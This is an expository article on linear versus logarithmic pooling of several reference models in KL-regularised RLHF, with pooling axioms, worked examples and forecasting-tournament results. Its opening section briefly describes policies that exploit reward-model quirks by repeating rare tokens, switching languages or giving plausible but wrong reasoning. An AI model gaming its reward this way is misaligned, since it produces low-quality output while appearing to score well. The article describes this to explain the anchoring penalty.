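# Logarithmic versus linear pooling when anchoring a policy to several prior models

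## Reference models, penalties and the two ways of averaging them

Linear pooling and logarithmic pooling are two rules for combining several probability distributions into one. The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic mean, and the logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians have long used both to combine the opinions of experts. The same choice now comes up in training language models, where a developer rewards a model for good responses while keeping it close to an existing model, or sometimes to several. The two pools can permit very different behaviour even when they combine the same models with the same weights.

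### Why reward training has an anchor

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a complete response. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy* that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y given a prompt x. When the prompt is fixed, we can write π(y).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a policy to raise a reward, r(y). Usually, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each response, and training then makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score only approximates what people want. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that when training optimises the score too far, it tends to keep rising while the real quality of the responses peaks and then falls.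 Some policies learn to repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model favours them. Others switch languages, or produce mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. Lambert also reports a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in two, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

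The common remedy is to penalize the policy for moving away from a *reference model*, a fixed model that already writes well. This is usually the policy's own starting point, a model trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, justifies the penalty by pointing to errors in the reward model. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the reference as both a limit on how far the policy moves and a prior over language, so that fluency does not depend on the reward alone. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) fine-tune a small model against seven references. They regard the reference as little more than a check on grammatical coherence, with the preference data supplying most of the signal. If that holds generally,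 the choice of pool matters less than the theory would suggest.

Lambert finds that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty to anchor the policy to a reference model, but many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. They do so because their training runs are longer, they want the policy to explore, and a reward that checks a final answer is harder to exploit than a learned score.

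### KL divergence in each direction

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ),

which is the average, under p, of the logarithm of p over q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if p allows something to which q gives zero probability. It is also lopsided, and the difference between the pools grows out of that lopsidedness.

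Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, X and Y. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the policy gives them 0.5 each. With natural logarithms, KL(policy‖reference) is 0.5·log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61, while KL(reference‖policy) is about 0.64. If the reference instead gives Y a probability of one in a million, KL(policy‖reference) rises to about 6.2, but KL(reference‖policy) rises only to about 0.69. The effect is reversed if the reference gives each response 0.5 and the policy gives Y zero probability. KL(policy‖reference) is then only about 0.69, and KL(reference‖policy) is infinite.

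A *reverse KL penalty* penalises KL(policy‖reference), which averages over what the policy does, so it discourages new behaviour. A *forward KL penalty* uses KL(reference‖policy) instead. This averages over what the reference does and discourages the policy from giving up old behaviour. The reverse penalty is standard in RLHF and is easy to estimate by sampling a response from the policy and subtracting its log-probability under the reference from its log-probability under the policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two penalties when training a small model on mathematics and finds that the reverse penalty works better, probably because the forward one keeps the policy more random than mathematical reasoning needs.

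The forward direction is more familiar from pretraining. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that fitting a model to text amounts to minimising KL(data‖model), and that a model would incur an infinite loss if it gave zero probability to any sequence in the data. Language models therefore rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities are common. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a model can give every token some probability and still give a whole sequence an extremely small one. For example, a sequence of twenty tokens with probability one half each has a probability of about one in a million.

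### The best policy under a reverse penalty

With a single reference π_ref, the standard objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E_π[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

the expected reward minus the penalty. The factor β is the *penalty strength*: a large β keeps the policy near the reference, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. The problem has an exact solution,

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

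where Z is the sum of the numerator over all responses. Lambert gives the derivation in full, and it is short. The KL term is itself an average under π, so it merges with the expected reward into one average, that of r − β·log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which is the logarithm of π over π_ref·exp(r/β). Dividing that last product by Z makes it a proper probability distribution. What remains to be minimised is the KL divergence from π to this distribution, minus log Z. Since Z does not depend on π, the minimum comes where the divergence is zero, and that happens only when π equals the distribution.

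Multiplying a reference by exp(r/β) and rescaling is a *reward tilt*. In the first two-response case above, suppose Y earns a reward of 1 and X earns 0. At β = 1, the tilt raises Y's probability from 0.01 to only 0.027. At β = 0.2 it raises it to 0.60, and at β = 0.1 to 0.996.

The normalising constant cancels when one compares two responses. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy is their ratio under the reference times the exponential of their reward difference over β. If the rewards are equal, the two ratios are the same, however weak the penalty. A response with zero probability under the reference also keeps zero probability at any finite reward. Besides restraining training, the reference is therefore a factor in the optimal policy, so when several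 models are candidates for π_ref, the distribution used in that role shapes the final policy.

Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode seeking", because a distribution fitted with it can settle on one cluster of likely outcomes, and forward KL "mass covering", because a distribution fitted with it has to cover them all. In the same paper, GX-Chen and colleagues show that these labels do not carry over directly to reward training, where the penalty and the reward together determine the target. With a weak penalty, either direction of KL can produce an optimal policy concentrated on a single kind of good response.

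### Reasons for having several references

Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* that a single reference model offers a narrow range of knowledge and style, passes on its quirks, and leaves many other trained models unused. For instance, a translation model trained on one body of text may struggle with dialects.

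Specialisation is a related reason to combine several models. Lambert describes recent recipes in which developers train separate models for separate domains and then merge their skills into one model. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each used more than ten. The developers merge them by distillation, in which a student model learns from its teachers' probabilities, but they face much the same question of how to combine the models.

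A developer might also use several reference models for safety. They might have a capable model with some doubtful habits and a weaker one with a long record of harmless behaviour, and want to combine the first model's skill with the second's harmlessness. Or they might not fully trust any single model, and hope that models from different sources won't share the same fault.

These motives conflict, because a developer who merges specialists wants a policy that can do whatever any of them can do, while one who is hedging against a hidden fault wants a policy that does only what all of them would do.

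### Three pools

Let the references be π_1, π_2 and so on, with positive pooling weights w_i that sum to one. The *linear pool* is

Σ w_i · π_i(y).

The *logarithmic pool* is

Π π_i(y)^{w_i}, rescaled to sum to one.

The *harmonic pool* is

1 / Σ ( w_i / π_i(y) ), also rescaled.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example with two weather forecasters. One gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%; the other gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. With equal weights, the linear pool averages these probabilities to get 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%. The logarithmic pool averages log-odds, which is equivalent to taking geometric means of the odds. The forecasts are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4 as odds, so the pool is 15:3:2, or 75%, 15% and 10%. The harmonic pool, at about 81%, 11% and 8%, is further from the linear pool in the same direction. Before rescaling, the harmonic mean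 never exceeds the geometric mean, and the geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. The harmonic pool came into language-model training through Le and colleagues (2024), who could not solve the problem with several references exactly and optimised a lower bound instead.

*Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) describes a simple way to picture each of the two main pools. The linear pool is a mixture, so you can sample from it without computing an average, by picking one model at random according to the weights and letting that model write the whole response.

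The logarithmic pool is related to what Hinton calls a *product of experts*, which multiplies the models' probabilities together and rescales the result. One could sample from such a product, very slowly, by having every model generate independently and starting again until they all produce the same output. Hinton was interested in dividing the work among the experts. For sentences, one expert might enforce agreement of tense and another agreement of number, so that only a sentence acceptable to both would keep a high probability.

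The exponents in a logarithmic pool sum to one, unlike those in a plain product. If two identical models give a pair of responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their normalized product is 0.69 and 0.31, as though the second model were new evidence. The logarithmic pool keeps the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4.

### Three behaviours, two references

A small example shows how much the two pools can differ. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Both references often give A. Reference 1 also gives B but almost never C, while reference 2 also gives C but almost never B. The two references have equal weight.

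| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 0.6 | about 0.4 | 0.000001 |
| Reference 2 | 0.6 | 0.000001 | about 0.4 |
| Linear pool | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Harmonic pool | 0.99999 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |

For the logarithmic pool, the geometric mean is 0.6 for A and the square root of 0.4 × 0.000001, or about 0.00063, for both B and C. These three figures sum to about 0.601, and dividing each by that sum gives the row in the table. The sum equals one when the references are identical and falls as they diverge. Rescaling raises A's probability to 0.998, even though both references give it 0.6. In the linear pool, A's probability depends only on the probabilities the references give to A.

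Reference 1 gives B a probability of 0.4, but the logarithmic pool gives it only about 0.001, solely because reference 2 gives it a very low probability. This power of one reference to suppress a response is a *veto*, and its strength depends on the reference's probability for that response and its weight in the pool. If reference 2 gave B a probability of 10^-12, the logarithmic pool would give B about one in a million, while the linear pool would stay at 0.2. If reference 2 kept its original probabilities but had a weight of only 0.1, the logarithmic pool would give B about 0.16. Only a probability of exactly zero rules a response out of the logarithmic pool completely, and it does so at any positive weight. Aminian and colleagues observe that the logarithmic pool's *support*, the set of responses with more than zero probability, is the intersection of the references' supports, while the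 linear pool's support is their union.

In the linear pool, no single reference can veto a response. Reference 2 can halve B's probability, from 0.4 to 0.2, but cannot lower it further, because the pooled probability of a response y is at least w_i·π_i(y) for every reference i. A pool is called *mass covering* if it keeps probability on everything that any reference does. This is useful if B and C are the special skills of two experts, since the linear pool preserves both while the logarithmic pool nearly erases them. But if B is a harmful habit of reference 1, the linear pool still produces it one time in five.

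The final policy comes from applying a reward tilt to the pool in either row of the table. Enough reward can restore a behaviour that a veto has suppressed, and the amount needed depends on β. The logarithmic pool is also externally Bayesian, meaning that pooling opinions and then updating on evidence gives the same result as updating each opinion and then pooling. This property is relevant to the tilt because tilting by reward has the same form as updating on evidence.

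Neyman uses nearly identical numbers to argue for the veto. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed, seen nothing, and gives the three beds probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. A second expert has looked under the second bed, also seen nothing, and gives 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The linear pool leaves the third bed at 49.98%. The logarithmic pool raises it to about 94.6%, which is far more sensible because the two experts together have nearly ruled out the other beds.

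The argument depends on why a probability is low. Neyman's experts assign low probabilities because they have examined the evidence. A language model may assign a behaviour a probability of one in a million because its developers trained it to avoid that behaviour, or because nothing like it appeared in the training data. The logarithmic pool suppresses the behaviour equally in both cases.

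## What the theorems on pooling opinions prove

Statisticians developed the theory of both pools with panels of experts in mind. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, imagine a climate panel whose three members put the chance of a given rise in temperature at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The panel has to report one number, and many formulas could produce one. The usual approach is to list the properties a sensible formula should have, called axioms, and work out which formulas have all of them. One family of formulas may qualify, or several, or none.

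Unanimity preservation, the least controversial axiom, requires that if every expert holds the same distribution, the pool returns that distribution. The linear, logarithmic and harmonic pools all satisfy it, so the axiom gives no reason to choose one over another. Between the linear and logarithmic pools, only the linear pool satisfies marginalisation, which concerns merging outcomes, and only the logarithmic pool satisfies external Bayesianity, which concerns learning from evidence.

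### Merging outcomes

A pool has the *marginalisation property* if merging outcomes before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) states the property for any event, meaning any set of outcomes. Pooling the experts' full distributions and then adding up the event's probability must give the same result as having each expert add it up first and pooling only the totals. The linear pool has the property because it uses only weighted sums, and the order of addition doesn't matter.

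The logarithmic pool's result can depend on whether we merge responses before or after pooling. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, both references give A a probability of 0.6. If we first merge B and C into "anything but A", both references give the merged response 0.4, and the logarithmic pool returns the same 0.6 and 0.4. If we pool first and merge afterwards, A gets 0.998 and everything else gets 0.002.

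With language models, what counts as one outcome is partly a matter of choice, since B and C could be two wordings of the same answer. If each string of text is a separate outcome, the references disagree almost completely about how to word that answer, and the logarithmic pool nearly eliminates it. The references agree if wordings with the same meaning are counted together, and the answer then keeps its 0.4. The KL penalty is computed over strings, so a logarithmic pool of models that phrase things differently can suppress an answer that all of them often give, which a linear pool can't do. Merely relabelling the outcomes changes neither pool. A derivation in the discussion of *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, on the forum LessWrong, shows that geometric pooling of beliefs about a continuous quantity x agrees with geometric pooling of beliefs about y = f(x) when x and y correspond one to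 one.

Marginalisation nearly singles out the linear pool. According to Dietrich and List, McConway proved in 1981 that marginalisation is equivalent to *eventwise independence*, which requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the probabilities the experts give to that event. Aczél and Wagner in 1980, and McConway in 1981, also showed that when there are more than two outcomes, only linear pools both have this property and preserve unanimity. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) prove the counterpart for continuous quantities in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*.

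The result rules out formulas that eventwise independence seems to allow, such as different formulas for different events that give each expert more weight within their own field. Dietrich and List point out that the pooled probabilities might then not add up. A developer pooling reference models therefore cannot keep a linear pool while giving a coding model more weight on some responses to a prompt than on others. The developer can choose different weights for different prompts, because each prompt has its own distribution over responses.

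Dietrich and List give two practical arguments for eventwise independence. It lets a panel break a large problem into small ones and settle each event separately. It also protects the panel from a chairman who manipulates the agenda, since nobody can change the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of possibilities.

They also give reasons to doubt the marginalisation property. It seems odd that the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the probability each expert gives that combination, and not on the probabilities they give snow and wind separately. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) makes a stronger version of this objection. Mr X asks two political scientists he doesn't know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. He also asks them for the probability that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers to the second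 question affect how far he should trust them on the first, so much that a linear pool should give one of them all the weight. A pool with fixed weights and the marginalisation property ignores that information. The same could happen with reference models, since a model that often writes nonsense in response to a prompt is probably a poor guide to the sensible responses too.

Another objection to linear pooling is that it can make independent traits correlated. Suppose reference 1 writes formally with probability 0.9 and at length with probability 0.9, reference 2 does each with probability 0.1, and the two traits are independent within each reference. An equal linear pool shows each trait half the time but both together 41% of the time, where independence would give 25%. This happens because a formal response is more likely to have come from reference 1, which also tends to write at length.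 The equal logarithmic pool gives exactly 25%. Koliander and colleagues call this property factorisation preservation and show that logarithmic pools always have it, but it covers only distributions that split into separate factors in this way. Dietrich and List note that both linear and logarithmic pools can destroy independence between arbitrary events unless they copy one expert, and they doubt that a pool should preserve accidental independence.

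### Updating before or after pooling

The other main axiom comes from Madansky's *Externally Bayesian Groups* (RAND, 1964). A group is externally Bayesian if its decisions look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. For a pool, this means that when all the experts see the same new evidence, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after.

To update on evidence, a Bayesian multiplies the probability of each outcome y by a likelihood L(y), which is the probability of seeing that evidence if y is true, and rescales. Expert i's updated distribution is therefore

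π_i(y) · L(y) / Z_i,

where Z_i is the average of L under π_i. The weighted geometric mean of these updated distributions is

Π [ π_i(y) · L(y) / Z_i ]^{w_i} = Π π_i(y)^{w_i} · L(y)^{Σ w_i} · Π Z_i^{−w_i}.

Since the weights sum to one, the middle factor is L(y). The last factor is the same for every outcome, so rescaling removes it. This leaves the logarithmic pool of the original distributions multiplied by L, which is the result of pooling first and updating afterwards. The proof also shows why the weights must sum to one, a requirement that *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) derives by the same substitution. If they summed to two, pooling the updated opinions would count the evidence twice.

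For the linear pool, updating the mixture means multiplying it by L, and

Σ w_i · π_i(y) · L(y) = Σ w_i · Z_i · [ π_i(y) · L(y) / Z_i ].

The bracket is expert i's updated distribution, so the updated mixture is a mixture of the updated experts with new weights proportional to w_i·Z_i. The new weights shift toward experts who thought the evidence more likely. Pooling the updated experts with the old weights gives a different answer.

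The two means differ in how the experts' normalizing constants affect the pool. Updating multiplies an expert's probabilities by L(y), which is the same for all experts, and by 1/Z_i, which is the same for all outcomes but varies between experts. L(y) factors out of both means. In a geometric mean, the 1/Z_i factors combine into a single constant, which rescaling removes. In an arithmetic mean, each 1/Z_i changes that expert's share of the pool.

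Bacharach introduced the logarithmic pool in the 1970s, according to the history in *Conditionally Externally Bayesian Graphs*. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, then proved a converse to the result above, showing that under certain conditions the logarithmic pool with weights summing to one is the only externally Bayesian formula. *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) states the most important condition, which is that the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities the experts give it. This must mean the value before rescaling, since rescaling brings in all the other outcomes. Koliander and colleagues call this condition the likelihood principle and confirm that, together with external Bayesianity, it is equivalent to logarithmic pooling.

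Without that condition, other formulas qualify. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) describe all of them in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. Dietrich and List explain that some are logarithmic pools whose weights depend on the opinions. The weights only have to be the same for two sets of opinions if shared evidence could turn one set into the other. Dietrich and List regard the extra axioms that rule these formulas out as technical, and conclude that nobody yet has a fully compelling axiomatic case for the logarithmic pool. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, agree that it is not the only pool that satisfies external Bayesianity and unanimity preservation, but think it is arguably the most natural.

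Later work sometimes omits the qualification in Genest's theorem. Huang (2025), in *LLM-Prior*, uses language models to turn written descriptions into prior distributions, such as beliefs about the bias of a coin, and combines several models' priors with a logarithmic pool. Huang justifies this choice by saying that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian one, which is a stronger claim than Genest proved.

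### Why the two demands conflict

No useful pool satisfies both marginalisation and external Bayesianity. With more than two outcomes, marginalisation and unanimity preservation force the pool to be linear with fixed weights. By the formulas above, updating a linear pool on evidence makes its weights proportional to w_i·Z_i, whereas external Bayesianity requires them to remain w_i. If two experts both have positive weight, their weights remain the same for every possible piece of evidence only if their Z_i are always equal, which means that they hold identical opinions. A pool that satisfies both properties even when experts disagree must therefore give all its weight to one expert.

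Koliander and colleagues prove the same for continuous quantities and call such a pool a dictatorship. Genest similarly concluded in another paper that two intuitively appealing axioms of group rationality lead to a consensus that depends on only one of the opinions. Dictatorship satisfies ten of the twelve axioms that Koliander and colleagues consider, more than any other pool in their comparison. They take this as a warning that a pool with many attractive properties may still be useless.

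The conflict disappears when there are only two outcomes, because there is nothing to merge. With three or more outcomes, the harmonic pool has neither property.

### Tuning before or after pooling

A reward tilt uses exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood L, so the theorems apply to the order in which a developer tunes and pools the models.

A developer can tune each reference on the same reward at the same β and then pool the resulting policies, or pool the references first and tune once against the pool. Both routes produce the same policy if the pool is logarithmic and training reaches the optimum each time. With a linear pool the results differ, because tuning against the mixture gives a mixture of the tuned policies with weights proportional to w_i·Z_i rather than w_i, where Z_i is now reference i's average of exp(r/β).

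In the A/B/C example, suppose B earns a reward with r/β = 3 and the other responses earn nothing. The tilt multiplies B's probability by about 20.1. Reference 1 gives B a probability of 0.4, so its Z is 0.6 + 0.4 × 20.1, or about 8.63. Reference 2 almost never gives B, so its Z is about 1. Reference 1's weight in the tuned mixture therefore rises from 0.5 to 8.63/9.63, or about 0.90.

| | A | B | C |
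|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, pool then tune | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Linear, tune then pool | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic, either order | 0.978 | 0.021 | 0.001 |

If the developer tunes the linear pool, the probability of reference 2's special response, C, falls to nearly zero. If they tune the references separately and then mix them equally, C keeps its probability of 0.20, because tuning barely changes reference 2 and reference 2's weight stays at one half.

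The shift in weight grows quickly with the reward. Reference 1's weight is 0.63 at r/β = 1 and 0.98 at r/β = 5. Halving β has the same effect as doubling the reward, so a developer who weakens the penalty also changes the balance between the references. Tuning the harmonic pool shifts weight in the opposite direction, and only the logarithmic pool keeps its weights unchanged. For the harmonic pool, the same algebra shows that tuning is equivalent to harmonically pooling the tuned policies with weights proportional to w_i/Z_i, so reference 1's weight falls to about 0.10 at r/β = 3.

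This is useful when different teams have each tuned a reference on a shared reward. With a logarithmic pool, a developer can combine the finished policies and get the policy that joint training would have produced. With a linear pool, the developer would also need every Z_i for every prompt, since both the reward and the references' response probabilities depend on the prompt. Z_i can be estimated by sampling responses from the reference, but at a low β a few rare responses with very high rewards can dominate the average and make the estimate unreliable.

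The logarithmic result also extends to different rewards. Tuning reference 1 on reward r_1 and reference 2 on r_2, both at the same β, and then pooling the tuned policies logarithmically gives the same policy as pooling the original references first and tuning the result on the weighted average reward, w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2. This is a case of what Koliander and colleagues call generalised Bayesianity, which holds when a single combined likelihood, independent of the experts' opinions, can replace the separate ones. The linear pool lacks this property because the combined effect depends on each Z_i.

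### Whether a group should reason like one person

Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian statistician, doubted that the conflict between the axioms mattered. He thought there was no reason to expect a pooled distribution to behave like an individual's belief, because it isn't one, as Dong, Liao and colleagues report in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). They attribute the same criticism to Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), a widely used survey of the field.

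Lindley preferred to start with one decision-maker who treats the experts' opinions as data. This *supra-Bayesian* has their own prior and updates it on hearing, for example, that one expert said 0.3 and another 0.7. The method is consistent, but it requires a model of how likely each expert is to give each opinion in each state of the world, including how far the experts tend to err together. Dietrich and List doubt that a group could find such a model in practice, let alone agree on one. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for geometric pooling*, identify conditions under which the supra-Bayesian's answer matches the logarithmic pool. They call these conditions, which include a common prior, restrictive.

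Dietrich and List defend external Bayesianity without assuming that the group has a mind. If the order of updating and pooling affects the result, whoever controls the timing can influence it, for instance by holding back a relevant fact until after the experts have pooled. This argument applies fairly well to training. Under a linear pool, two developers with the same references, weights, reward and β can end up with different policies because one pooled earlier, which makes a model harder to reproduce or audit. The argument isn't decisive, though, because a developer can avoid the problem by fixing the order in advance.

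### Whether the weights should move

A Bayesian can also object that external Bayesianity is the wrong requirement. Suppose that exactly one expert has the right model of the world, and that w_i is the probability that it is expert i. The linear pool is then the overall probability of each outcome. If expert i gave the new evidence probability Z_i, Bayes' rule changes that expert's weight to w_i·Z_i, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. On this reading, the linear pool fails the axiom because the axiom holds the weights fixed when a Bayesian would revise them. Bayesian model averaging, a standard statistical method, revises them in this way. Koliander and colleagues describe it as an average of the models' distributions, with each model weighted by its probability given the data.

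*Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) defends the linear pool, which many researchers had dismissed because it fails external Bayesianity and does not preserve independence. If each expert learned their beliefs from a separate set of data, then under some intuitive assumptions the linear pool matches what one person would have learned from all the data combined. This setting is closer to that of language models than a panel of forecasters is, because language models are also distributions learned from data. If two models have each learned the response frequencies in their own collection of text, a mixture weighted by collection size gives the frequencies in the combined text, whereas a geometric mean generally does not.

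Whether the shift in weight is desirable during fine-tuning depends on why one reference gets more reward. If B is a real skill of reference 1, it makes sense to rely more on that model for prompts where the skill helps. But if B is a bad habit that the reward model overrates, tuning moves nine-tenths of the weight to the model with the habit. The logarithmic pool also makes B more likely, but it keeps reference 2's veto at full strength, and B's probability only reaches 0.021.

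### Shared and independent evidence

The case for the logarithmic pool also assumes that the experts have seen the same evidence. Dietrich and List contrast a panel whose members have shared all their information with one whose members each have private information. Suppose every member of the climate panel gives an event a probability of 0.9. If they are all interpreting the same data, the panel should report 0.9. But if they began with a much lower probability and each found separate evidence for the event, the panel has more evidence than any one member and should report more than 0.9, so its pooling rule should not preserve unanimity.

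For private evidence, Dietrich and List replace external Bayesianity with *individualwise Bayesianity*, which requires the pooled opinion to be the same whether one expert learns a fact before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. They prove that only *multiplicative* pools have this property. These pools multiply the experts' probabilities together with a fixed calibrating distribution, then rescale. When n experts share a prior p, the calibrating distribution should be proportional to 1/p^{n−1}, so that the prior counts only once.

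If two experts both say 0.9 and the prior was 0.5, the formula gives odds of 0.81 to 0.01, or a probability of about 0.988. If the prior was already 0.9, neither expert has learned anything that favours the event, and the formula correctly returns 0.9. The exponents on the experts' opinions in this formula sum to two. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) makes the same distinction when combining statistical models. External Bayesianity is an argument for logarithmic pooling when the models share their data, but it does not apply when each model has its own data.

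The choice between logarithmic and multiplicative pooling matters when the references are fine-tuned from a common base π_0. Suppose each reference π_i is proportional to π_0 · exp(r_i/β), with the same β for both. Their equal logarithmic pool averages the two rewards, giving π_0 · exp((r_1 + r_2)/2β) after rescaling. The multiplicative pool, π_1 · π_2/π_0, adds them, giving π_0 · exp((r_1 + r_2)/β) after rescaling. If r_1 and r_2 are the same reward, averaging is right because adding counts it twice. If they reward different qualities, such as accuracy and politeness, averaging leaves each at half strength.

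Real references will usually overlap in part, because models from different developers learn from much of the same public text. Roche, who pools the predictions of simple statistical models, explains that weights that sum to one implicitly assume the sources overlap as much as possible, so the pooled probabilities tend to be too cautious. Giving each source a weight of one assumes that the sources are independent, so the pooled probabilities may be too confident. Roche therefore learns the weights from examples. On a set of breast-cancer diagnoses, the learned weights had no clear relation to how well each feature distinguished the cases on its own, because they also depended on the overlap between features. A developer who sets pooling weights by ranking the references on a benchmark would not account for this overlap.

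Dietrich and List conclude that the right pooling rule depends on its purpose. They think linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure that gives everyone's opinion some influence on the result, but not as a way of reaching well-founded beliefs. For that they favour the logarithmic pool when information is shared and the multiplicative pool when it is private. Their verdict on linear pooling seems too strong, at least where the distributions are records of what each source has seen, because linear pooling can then be defended as learning from the combined data.

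### Whether a reward is evidence

All of this treats exp(r/β) as a likelihood, which is mathematically valid. Dietrich and List require a likelihood to be positive and the same for every expert, even if the experts' priors differ, and a shared reward meets both conditions. The likelihood can also correspond to an event. Suppose a judge accepts each response y with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. If we draw responses from a reference and keep only those the judge accepts, they follow the reward-tilted distribution, so tuning is the same as conditioning on acceptance.

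The judge is hypothetical, however, and the developer sets its strictness through β. Changing β from 1 to 0.1 raises the likelihood to the tenth power, as though the judge had given the same verdict ten times independently. Nobody may choose the strength of real evidence like this. The reference models also differ from experts, because an expert's distribution describes uncertainty about which outcome is true, while a policy's distribution describes how often it gives each response, and several responses to a prompt may be equally good.

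The result about the order of tuning still holds despite these differences, because its proof uses only multiplication by a common positive factor. The arguments about rationality are less secure. The Bayesian case for changing the weights relies on Z_i being the probability that reference i gave to something that happened. In fine-tuning, Z_i measures how well a reference's usual responses score with the reward model, so a high Z_i is a reason to trust the reference more only to the extent that the reward model is right.

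## How the two pools perform on records of human forecasts

The theorems show what each pool preserves, but not which is more accurate. Forecasting tournaments can test this because many people give probabilities for the same events, and the outcomes are later known. Most tournament questions have a yes-or-no answer. For those, the logarithmic pool averages the forecasters' log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), and converts the average back to a probability.

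The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

### Tournament results

Much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula with one adjustable parameter on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The formula beat several widely used alternatives. The forum post *Aggregating forecasts* explains that the formula averages log-odds and multiplies the average by a factor fitted to the data. A factor above one moves the pooled forecast towards 0 or 1, which forecasters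 call *extremising*. The post reports that the formula had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and the logarithmic pool, and that the best factor lay between 1.16 and 3.92. Because the formula includes this fitted factor, its success doesn't show how the plain linear and logarithmic pools compare.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) compared the two pools on forecasts by 44 "superforecasters", whom the project had picked for their results the year before. The forecasts covered 123 events, of which 23 happened, with about 24 forecasts per event. The linear pool (the mean of probabilities) scored 0.132 and the logarithmic pool (the mean of log-odds) scored 0.128, where lower is better. Forecasting 19% for every event, which is the share that happened, would have scored 0.152, so the logarithmic pool improved on that baseline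 by about a fifth more than the linear pool did. A gap of 0.004 on 123 events is too small to be strong evidence that the logarithmic pool is better.

In the same comparison, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar replaced forecasts of 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999 to keep the log-odds finite. Otherwise, a single mistaken forecast of 0 or 1 would have set the logarithmic pool to that value, whatever the other forecasters said.

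Results from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, show the same pattern. On 899 resolved questions, the mean of probabilities scores 0.138 and the mean of log-odds 0.130 (lower is better) when every forecast counts equally. Giving recent forecasts more weight improves the scores to 0.122 and 0.116, a larger gain than switching pools gives.

*Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) reports a much larger gain. Turner and colleagues tested several ways of correcting people's forecasts before or after averaging, on either the probability or the log-odds scale. The best of their simpler methods corrected each person's forecasts and then averaged the log-odds. It improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the problems. However, the 26.7% gain combines the benefits of correcting the forecasts and averaging log-odds.

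### Why averages are too cautious

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is never calibrated if the forecasts differ and more than one has positive weight. The average is also less sharp than it should be, meaning it is too far from 0 and 1.

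A short calculation shows why. Let p = Σ w_i·p_i be the linear pool, and write E for the average over many events. Calibration implies that E[o·p_i] = E[p_i²] for each forecaster, so

E[o·p] = Σ w_i · E[p_i²] > E[p²].

The inequality holds because the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares whenever the forecasters disagree. If the pool were calibrated, E[o·p] and E[p²] would be equal. The direction of the inequality means that outcomes vary more than one for one with the pooled forecast, so events with high pooled forecasts tend to happen more often than the pool implies, and events with low ones less often.

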